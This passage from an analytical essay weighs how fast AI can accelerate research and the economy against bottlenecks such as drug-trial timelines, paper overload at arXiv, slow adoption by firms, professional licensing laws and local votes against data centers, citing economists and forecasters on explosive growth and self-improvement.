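Amodei suggested that people should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", and Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, took up the idea. (Benjamin Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, and a different person from Charles Jones.) In this model, a research project consists of many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that take up a share s of the budget, research speeds up by a factor of

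(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

This is the formula for perfect machines in the economy, except that the laboratory has a fixed budget and spends whatever it saves on the remaining tasks.

Wages make up about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, and equipment, materials and buildings make up the rest, so s is about one third. If σ is 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research 2.25 times as fast. This overstates the gain, because intelligence cannot replace a telescope or a building. If AI could do the work of only half of these non-wage inputs, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

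The picture changes when AI also takes over tasks from the researchers themselves. The table gives the speed of research, compared with today's, if machines do all of their tasks infinitely well:

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
| 75% | 36 | 216 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 |

The number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks for a tenfold speed-up to be possible, however well it does them. If it takes over 80% of them, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to achieve that speed-up.

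The value of 0.5 comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones's 2019 study of scientists and inventors in hundreds of fields. The study measured how well one team member's contribution makes up for another's, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that economics has not advanced nearly as fast as the computers economists use.

Jones and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Amodei imagines an AI that designs experiments and directs lab robots and technicians, which would cover most of what a senior biologist does. If AI could do most of the tasks, Jones's model would allow Amodei's tenfold speed-up. But the model may be too optimistic about biology because it measures progress per dollar and leaves out the time experiments take. A laboratory could spend its savings on a second year-long experiment, but that wouldn't let it finish the first in six months.

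### One drug from target to approval

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, credits AI with choosing the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis before, and with designing the molecule.

| Stage | Usual length, and share of drugs that move on | Rentosertib | What sets the pace |
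|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | about 18 months | ideas, chemistry and laboratory tests |
| Phase I: is it safe? | several months; 70% | completed | 20 to 100 volunteers |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years; 33% | 12 weeks of treatment; results in June 2025 | up to several hundred patients |
| Phase III: does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years; 25–30% | 320 patients, 52 weeks each; September 2026 to late 2029 | the disease, and finding patients |
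| Review | varies | approval in late 2029 or 2030, if all goes well | the regulator |

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual trial lengths and success rates, using figures from the FDA, the American drug regulator.

AI has shortened the first stage. Heffernan reports in *AI is finding drugs faster* that Insilico's 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average. The company also supplied the figure of 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods, so the saving of one to three years is its own estimate. In the Phase II trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This result is encouraging, but the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

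Phase III takes about three years, though each patient takes the drug for only one. The disease progresses slowly, so doctors need about a year to see whether the drug slows it, and AI cannot shorten that year. Finding patients probably takes most of the other two years. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) lists 47 hospitals and clinics, so each has to find about seven patients, or one every three to four months. More hospitals, or software that searches medical records for suitable patients, could shorten the search considerably.

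The regulator's review is a small part of the wait. The scientist leading the trial expects approval three to four years after it starts if conditions are favorable, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That leaves at most about a year after the last patient finishes. But regulators also decide how much evidence a company needs, which determines how long the trials take. The FDA and its European counterpart have introduced ten principles for the use of AI in drug development, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. Such guidance may make it easier for companies to use AI, but patients will still have to take the drug for a year.

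Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials, but argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell apart from chance, so a drug with half the effect generally needs a trial with four times as many patients. Drugs that work very well can therefore get through much faster, as the COVID vaccines did in nine months. But the virus was also spreading unusually quickly, which let large trials give a clear answer within months. A better example may be lirafugratinib, a drug for a rare bile duct cancer. The FDA approved it in September 2026 after a trial of only 116 patients without a comparison group, in which 46% responded.

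AI could speed up trials by designing drugs that work better, but it is too early to say whether it does. A 2024 analysis cited by City News Service found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, compared with about 70% of drugs in general, but did no better than others in Phase II. A newer count of 129 drugs put the Phase I pass rate at 78%. PYMNTS reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI now pass Phase II, against 29% across the industry, though the data are limited. If that difference is real, the same number of Phase II trials would send about one and a half times as many drugs into Phase III. Ren Feng, Insilico's chief scientific officer, says that AI has not yet shown a higher rate of clinical success because too few of its drugs have finished late-stage trials. A more basic reason for caution, according to the chemist and Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, is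 that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Relay Therapeutics did use machine learning in the work that led to lirafugratinib, and there is no consensus on how much AI a drug needs to count as AI-discovered. The next test is zasocitinib, which came partly from machine learning and partly from physics-based simulations. The FDA should decide on it in early 2027.

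### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Rentosertib's last trial will take three years, but mathematicians needed only a day to confirm an AI proof of the most famous open problem in their field. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he had found with Claude, was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

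More results followed within days. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes a proof OpenAI completed on November 24 that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Over decades, people had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37.

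In mathematics, an AI can try an idea, find the mistake and try again entirely inside a data center. Benjamin Jones had predicted that superintelligence could enormously speed up progress in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expected much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. The autumn's proofs fit his prediction about mathematics, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast AI can find cures.

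Even mathematics has a slow step if people are to understand the results. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says in the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* (2026) that correctness is not enough and that AI is sometimes very bad at explaining. Terence Tao of UCLA worries that publishing discoveries in bulk without context or explanation could harm the field. A computer can check 17 million lines in a day, but nobody can read that many in a year. This matters less to an engineer who only wants to use a theorem than to a mathematician who wants ideas for the next one.

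### Too many papers

Some researchers think AI could make science slower. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress seems to have stayed level or slowed. They compare giving scientists more tools for writing papers to adding lanes to a highway when the holdup is a toll booth.

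Scientists can read only so many papers. When thousands more appear, they tend to rely on the famous ones, so a strange new idea is less likely to be noticed. Universities make this worse by judging researchers on how much they publish. This rewards several safe papers over one risky project, and AI makes safe papers even easier to produce.

AI can also spread mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor found that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another review, of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID, found that none had produced a tool doctors could use. More subtly, AI may make accurate predictions from a wrong theory, which would lead scientists to keep the theory for longer. Astronomers once predicted the planets' movements very well using a model that put the Earth at the center, by adding more and more small circles to each orbit.

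Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science has slowed mainly because the easy discoveries are gone, since new fields keep opening up. If ideas are getting harder to find, millions of AI researchers would help, but if the problem is that too many papers are published, they could make it worse. Overproduction of papers probably isn't the full explanation, because research productivity also fell 18-fold at chip companies, which succeed by selling chips rather than publishing. Overproduction is more plausible as a problem for universities.

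Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their new papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before journals review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. In September 2026 there were also almost 9,000 requests for help from arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

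On October 1, 2026, arXiv responded by limiting everyone to two new papers a month, a rule it calls a stopgap while it improves its procedures. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. The increase isn't very surprising, since few people write more than two papers a month and the limit doesn't restrict the number of authors. But the rule treats good and bad work alike, so a mathematician whose AI solves ten open problems in a month has to choose two of them or post the results somewhere else.

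The surge in low-quality AI-written papers seems to have done only modest damage so far. ITHome's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says it has delayed good papers by days to weeks. That is short compared with the three years a drug trial takes. The time readers waste on poor papers may do more harm, but nobody has measured it.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the AI of 2025, while company leaders who promise a century of progress in a decade have far more capable systems in mind. The objection has become stronger since then, at least in mathematics, where a computer can now check many proofs that would once have waited for human referees. AI can also help readers find papers worth reading, and Buzzard says nobody can look through all the new ones each day without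 it.

### Fewer slow steps

AI would help experimental science most by reducing the number of slow steps. Scientists can replace some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists previously had to work out in the laboratory. Robots can run many experiments at once, day and night, although they don't make cells grow faster. AI can also choose experiments better, so that a project needs, say, four rounds instead of eight.

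Choosing better which drugs to test could bring large gains. On the FDA's figures, only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter trials make it through all three phases. If AI could pick out the successful ones beforehand, companies would have to test only about one fifteenth as many drugs for each success. The number of patients needed would fall by less, because Phase III needs the most patients and most failing drugs never get that far. With the same number of patients, companies could produce perhaps five times as many new drugs, though each would still take years to test. Predicting success this well would also require the good models of patients that Levitt says are missing. Benjamin Jones points out that even AlphaFold, an enormous advance on one problem, has not done much on its own to speed up drug design as a whole.

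Researchers may also not know how many steps it will take to solve a problem until they are well into it. Second Thoughts' older essay *The AI Progress Paradox* gives cancer as an example. Doctors found drugs that killed cancer cells, then learned that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and then that tumors evolve to resist treatment. AI might speed up each round, but the next problem may appear only after patients have taken the drug for a while.

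Aging is the hardest case, because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer could last for decades. Amodei thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological measure of aging that changes long before people die. Insilico Medicine reports in *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) that six "aging clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, all gave lower ages for patients after 12 weeks of treatment with rentosertib. The data came from only 42 patients, all with a serious lung disease, and nobody knows whether a lower reading means a longer life. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for many years, but only once for each clock. If a clock proved reliable, later trials could use it and finish in months.

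## Laws, local opposition and slow adoption

Even after a drug or a program passes its tests, doctors must be willing to prescribe the drug, and firms must be willing and allowed to rely on the program. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, think this kind of adoption will take decades. More than a billion people have taken up chatbots in under four years, but opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a hospital around one.

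### Learning from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need to learn from real use, which slowed self-driving cars, also limits how fast many other products can develop. When an AI books travel or drafts legal complaints, the company developing it learns the most from mistakes made with real customers. If those mistakes can cost money or hurt someone, the company has to start with a small trial and fix what goes wrong before expanding it.

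Much of what an AI would have to learn is not written down. Experienced staff know which rules their colleagues really follow and which customers need a phone call, and an AI can learn this only by working alongside them. Privacy rules may also stop a hospital from sharing its data with an AI company. An AI may therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organization.

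Factories were also slow to benefit from electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors had hardly any visible effect on productivity. Owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan (2026) said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the equivalent reorganization for AI has barely started.

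The keynote also gives a technical reason for slow adoption, the unreliability of AI agents. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark might always succeed at 70% of the tasks and always fail at the rest, so a firm could give it the tasks it does well. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, which leaves it only a 3% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.7^10). Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency, along with other aspects of reliability, in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The measurements predate the models of autumn 2026, which may well do better.

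Narayanan thinks that, for now, a firm can use an agent for many kinds of task where mistakes are serious only if a person supervises it. Supervision limits how much time the agent can save. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work in software engineering. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, installing it and taking responsibility for it. If AI reduced the coding time to zero, a project would still take two thirds as long as before, so engineers could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects.

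### Cotra's replies

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed what would prove the speed limit wrong. Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, suggested that AI might learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations. After ten million practice rounds on video games, an AI might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. She also suspected that reliability depends on a few general skills, such as noticing one's own mistakes, so an AI that acquired them could become reliable at many jobs at once. Narayanan agreed that strong evidence of such transfer would count against the speed limit, but had not seen any.

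Cotra's main worry was that AI companies do not have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. They can use it in their own research, where mistakes do relatively little harm and no licensing board has to approve its use. If they focused mostly on this and sold just enough products to keep investors interested, outsiders might notice little until a far more capable system arrived. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to require real customers. But he said his views would change substantially if AI companies' internal records showed AI leading teams and moving significant sums of money.

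Narayanan and Cotra were also asking different questions. Narayanan asked when AI would have changed most of the economy, which depends on how soon the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt it. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear, and people who use AI to do harm don't wait for regulatory approval.

The evidence since then supports Cotra about what happens inside AI companies. According to Rodriguez, METR's study of Anthropic drew on three internal models that were better than anything the public had seen. Anthropic had said in August that its AI was not yet fitting two years of progress into one. After reading METR's report, Cotra said in a comment quoted by thezvi that the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a margin of error wide enough to be consistent with either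 view. That estimate is higher than the 1.5-fold speed-up that Narayanan's division of software work would allow, although it measures how fast models improve rather than how quickly engineers finish projects.

The other half of Cotra's worry has not come true so far. AI companies have sold a great deal to the public instead of focusing on internal use. In a review of forecasts for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI revenue.

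Narayanan has become a little more cautious in return. The 2025 essay made no exception for very fast progress in AI methods, but in the 2026 keynote he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He still doubts that such a break would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory. He says those obstacles would gradually fall even if models stopped improving tomorrow, perhaps over a couple of decades. In August 2026 he and Kapoor also published an essay arguing that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In *At a glance*, an index of their work, they describe this as early evidence from two case studies, which is weaker than the evidence from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic.

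Cotra has since made a bolder forecast about the physical world in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be "self-sufficient" within ten years, meaning it could run its own mines, power plants and chip factories if every person disappeared. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years.

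Lee's best example is a small wheeled robot, made by the company Starship, that delivers meals at four miles an hour. It worked so well six years ago that Lee expected to see it everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects the reason is repair costs and thin profit margins rather than regulation. Changing the law would do little for a product like that. Cotra replies that in a business as profitable as chipmaking, companies will have strong reasons to train AI on the jobs that hold up production. That seems right for chips, but companies have less reason to hurry in a lot of ordinary work.

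### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI use give very different answers because they measure different things. OpenAI counts anyone who uses its products in a given week. Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use it, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyzes the answers to extra questions the bureau added to its regular survey. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies whether AI has affected their operating profit.

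| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weekly users of OpenAI's products, September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year, third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| American employees who use it daily | 16% |
| American firms that use AI in at least one function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Share of workers employed by those firms | 32% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, 2026 | 37%, unchanged |

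More employees say they use AI than work for firms that say they use it. This may partly be because the surveys took place months apart and Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Some employees probably also use it without their managers knowing. An employee can start using AI immediately, while a firm may first have to check its contracts, protect its data and retrain people.

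Large firms have adopted AI the most. The 18% and 32% figures imply that firms using AI have about twice as many workers, on average, as firms that don't. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50–60% use it. But 57% of the firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer functions, with sales among the most common. By December 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census figures reported by Fortune, up roughly seven percentage points in a year. At that rate, half would use it by about the middle of 2030, though adoption seldom grows so steadily.

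Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, finds that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier version of this comparison, because personal computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and because someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who works with AI all day. Gallup's low figure for daily use supports their objection, at least for work.

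McKinsey's flat 37% is harder to interpret. It suggests that AI's spread has not brought profits to many more companies, but it doesn't measure whether the gains are growing at companies that already had them. Profit can also miss some benefits. If every accounting firm saves money with AI and competition forces them to cut prices, their clients gain and the firms report no effect on profit. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they pay for it, equal to about half a percent of the economy.

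Slow adoption may also be reasonable. Narayanan suggests that people who have tried AI at work and given up may know something about its limits that AI companies don't. If unreliable agents are the main obstacle, better models could remove it quickly, but they would do much less about a law that requires a person to be involved.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Most medical imaging software is meant to assist a doctor. A US hospital that wanted software to read mammograms without one would need the FDA to authorize the software for that use. Even then, the hospital would still need radiologists, however accurate the software was, because federal mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each scan.

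How much work such a rule preserves depends on what doctors did before. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University and published in 2023, software sorted the scans by risk, and most went to one radiologist instead of two. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers. American clinics normally use only one radiologist, so the software can speed up that person's work but has no second reader to replace. As long as every scan needs one doctor's attention, doctors' time limits how many scans can be read.

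Liability gives software companies their own reason to keep a doctor involved. If radiologists missed two cancers in every thousand scans and a machine missed only one, patients would be better off with the machine, and there would be fewer lawsuits in total. But a developer whose software works alone might be liable for every remaining mistake, while before it could blame the radiologist who signed the report. The developer will either charge enough to cover those claims or sell the software as an assistant.

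Companies can sometimes get past both obstacles. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist looking at the images, and its maker accepted responsibility for the diagnoses. But that was a narrow task with a clear answer and too few specialists to do it, whereas a radiologist's job has many parts. Narayanan thinks rules that forbid today's AI often exist for good reasons, but that legislators will have to change them before firms can use AI fully.

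### When competition removes a barrier

Competition pushes firms to rely on AI. Cotra described a future in which chief executives are only nominally in charge, because any company that didn't let AI make its decisions would lose to those that did. Narayanan agreed that the world was heading that way, though he expected it to take decades. Competitive pressure is effective at overcoming a firm's own caution, but much less effective against a law that binds all the firms in a market equally, unless their customers or projects can move elsewhere.

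Companies testing self-driving cars could move to states with lighter rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which had far lighter rules and a governor who welcomed them. Waymo, Google's sister company, was also testing near Phoenix and began running cars there with nobody at the wheel. California, which had required a human driver in every test car, allowed driverless tests from April 2018. Competition with Arizona was probably only part of the reason, since the technology had also improved by then.

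In March 2018, after the move, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state suspended Uber's tests, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. Waymo continued and now has cars that work. Competition between states helped remove a legal barrier to testing, but Lee expects that building enough cars and getting approval in more places will still take years.

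Legal services have proved much harder to open up. American states forbid anyone without a license from practicing law, and nearly all stop non-lawyers from owning law firms. A software company therefore cannot simply hire lawyers, automate most of their work and sell the result. Utah began a trial of looser rules in 2020, and Arizona dropped its ban on outside owners in 2021. Hardly any other states followed over the next few years. In 2022, California's legislature restricted the state bar's work on similar changes.

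A Californian with a case in a California court cannot take it to Arizona, so California loses no visible business by keeping its rules. Lawyers are well organized, while the clients who might have paid less under different rules are scattered. Narayanan points out that AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which may even give lawyers more work.

### Votes against data centers

Developers have some choice about where to build data centers, since chatbot users don't notice where the computers are. That choice matters because many Americans do not want to live near a data center. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The news organization Capital B reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and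 air pollution.

The results probably exaggerate how hostile the average town is, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have already organized against a project. The 41 measures also restrict construction in various ways, and not all of them are bans. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a developer that loses a vote in one can usually look for land in another, and some places will want the tax revenue.

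Moving a project to another site still takes time. A large data center needs land, fiber-optic cables and, above all, power, and the developer may have to join a new queue for a grid connection. A lost vote therefore mainly delays that project, and it need not delay AI as a whole if the chips can go into another building. But when companies are already waiting for data centers, as Microsoft was this autumn, there may be no other building ready.

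Statewide restrictions would be much harder to avoid than local ones. A developer can move to the next county and keep the same power company and many of the same workers, but leaving the state may mean finding new ones. A developer could also build abroad, but would need another government's permission and, for the most advanced chips, possibly an American export license.

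## The argument that frictions only delay the effects of AI

A developer that loses a vote over a data center in one county can usually build in another a year or two later. Some economists and forecasters expect most frictions on AI to end like this. Written out as premises, their reasoning is roughly:

1. A sufficiently capable AI can do the work of any scarce input, replace it, or help people produce more of it.
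2. The more a barrier holds back, the more someone stands to gain by removing it.
3. No barrier is permanent.
4. So the effects of AI will come later, but they will be just as large.

This is stronger than anything its best-known supporters say. They give probabilities, and not especially high ones.

### Who makes the argument

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, comes close to arguing that frictions only delay the effects of AI. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, expects "huge incentives to remove bottlenecks" and thinks it would be enough for one country to remove them. An AI that had taken over most mental work could put an enormous effort into automating the remaining tasks, and firms could reorganize so that some of those tasks were no longer needed. But Davidson says only that the chance of a bottleneck preventing growth of 30% a year is less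 than one half, and admits to having spent very little time on the question. Davidson puts the chance of such growth by 2100 at about 30%, which allows for the possibility that nobody builds capable enough AI by then.

Davidson treats AI differently from electricity or computers because it could restart a feedback loop that once sped up growth. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth gradually sped up. After about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, and growth settled at around 2% a year. An economy can no longer turn its extra output into more people in this way, but it could turn it into more AI workers.

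Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, rely on the same mechanism and then go through nine objections. They rate how likely each one is to prevent growth of 30% a year, supposing that AI can do most or all human tasks:

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rewards are huge, and training keeps getting cheaper | 10–33% |
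| Land, energy or capital runs short | There is room for output to grow at least a hundredfold | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks add the most, so growth comes in a rush at the end | 10–33% |
| AI doesn't reliably do what people want | It would have to leave about a quarter of tasks to people | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies would adapt | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | 1–10% |
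| People prefer goods and services from people | Too few tasks are like this | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace workers in general | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | They are too far off to matter this century | 1–10% |

Their overall verdict is "about as likely as not", which they define as 33–66%.

The economist Charles Jones makes the milder claim that changes can still be very large in the end if they take 30 years instead of 5. His claim allows for frictions to reduce the effects of AI as well as delay them. In the model Jones built with Tonetti, growth eventually falls below today's rate if people always have to do a few of the tasks.

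### Inputs that AI cannot make

AI could probably relieve most shortages of physical resources. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy before it ran out of sunlight, and that people have built on only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land. They also estimate, more roughly, a 40% chance that growth would meet a new bottleneck before speeding up another tenfold. This assumes that bottlenecks turn up about as often as they did after the agricultural era, when growth sped up about thirtyfold before falling birth rates limited it. One past bottleneck is weak evidence, and they settle on a lower figure after looking at particular resources.

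A shortage of time is harder to relieve than a shortage of energy. A drug trial that has to follow patients for a year takes a year however capable AI becomes, so AI can only make the wait matter less.

Some services also need to come from a human. If a patient wants a human nurse, even a very skilled robot won't do. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that 5–10% of today's tasks are like this. Even if the share were 25%, and other goods were poor substitutes for these services, they find that output could still rise eightfold.

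### How factories took up electricity

Electric power is the best historical case for the view that frictions only delay a technology's effects. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. At first, most owners who bought an electric motor put it where the engine had been. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The large gains came later, when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others.

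In 1900, eighteen years after Edison's first central power station opened, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By 1920 they supplied about half. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year over those two decades, and by about 5% a year in the 1920s. The main barrier had been the old buildings, which owners eventually replaced because the buildings wore out and because competitors with new ones made goods more cheaply.

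Legal bans also failed to contain the machines of the industrial revolution for long. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and, for much of that time, the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the bans as the closest precedent for restricting a technology as valuable as AI. They are a good precedent for algorithms, which a person can carry abroad in their head, but a weaker one for advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make.

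### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

Frictions have delayed other technologies for much longer. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but it had 104. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned, interest rates rose, and new safety rules forced builders to change designs halfway through construction. Utilities canceled more than 100 orders. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 turned many people against nuclear power, but utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by then. Nobody in the United States started building another reactor until 2013. The two that Georgia Power completed in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate.

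Supersonic flight did even worse, and airline passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise.

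People would gain more from AI than from either of these technologies. A nuclear plant makes the same electricity as a gas plant, so a country that gives up on reactors loses only the difference in cost and the cleaner air. Concorde saved a traveler three or four hours. France is a fair test of Davidson's idea that one country is enough. It came to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors, but it did not grow so rich that Americans had to copy it. Other countries would find it much harder to ignore a country whose machines could do nearly all its work.

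Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to look more like nuclear arms control than nuclear energy regulation, with countries cooperating, but imperfectly. But arms control has worked better than this comparison implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are only nine today.

Many of the barriers to using AI look like the ones that stopped nuclear reactors. A rule that a doctor must read every mammogram costs the public something, but probably not enough to make anyone fight hard for its repeal, while radiologists have a lot to lose from its repeal. The reward for removing a barrier also depends on how many others remain. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move freely into the tasks that machines can't do, perfect automation multiplies output by 1/f²,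 where f is the share of tasks left to people. Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%. Reducing the share left to people from a fifth to a tenth quadruples it. So the incentive to remove barriers is weak at the beginning, when there are the most of them, and becomes overwhelming only when few remain.

A bigger reward can revive a stalled technology. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island because it needed power for its data centers. The reactor had closed in 2019, and its owner plans to restart it. In June 2025 the US president ordered the aviation regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land. The barriers to nuclear power and supersonic flight may turn out to have only delayed them, by about half a century.

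### One barrier after another

Progress can be slow even if every barrier is temporary, because removing one often exposes the next, as happened when memory replaced packaging as the main constraint on AI chips. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the future as a race between bottlenecks and innovations, in which growth stays steady if the two keep pace and takes off only if innovations pull ahead.

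Suppose that no barrier is permanent, that output doubles each time one falls, and that the first takes five years to remove. If each later one also takes five years, the economy grows by about 15% a year until none are left. If each takes half as long as the one before, they are all gone within ten years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, output is eight times as high after 35 years, but the next doubling takes another 40.

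The ten-year case works only because the time per barrier shrinks toward zero. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that the same condition applies when AI improves AI. Some economic models of this process have capability rising to infinity by a particular date. Ord shows that this can't happen unless the time for one round of improvement rapidly approaches zero, however much each round adds. If every round includes a training run or an experiment with a minimum length, growth can still get faster for a while, but the models' infinite end point disappears. (Ord does not think anyone expects real infinities. The question is how long such a model stays accurate before something else takes over.)

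An AI's capability could stay below a fixed limit even if nothing ever stopped it from improving. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of an AI that improves itself forever, each time by half as much as the time before. Its capability might go from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75 and 1.875, but it would never get past 2.

### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) questions whether AI will become capable enough to overcome the barriers, or at least whether it will do so quickly. Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will soon be orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The paper lists several reasons for doubt, including the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, bottlenecks and physical constraints, but Thorstad does not regard any of them as decisive.

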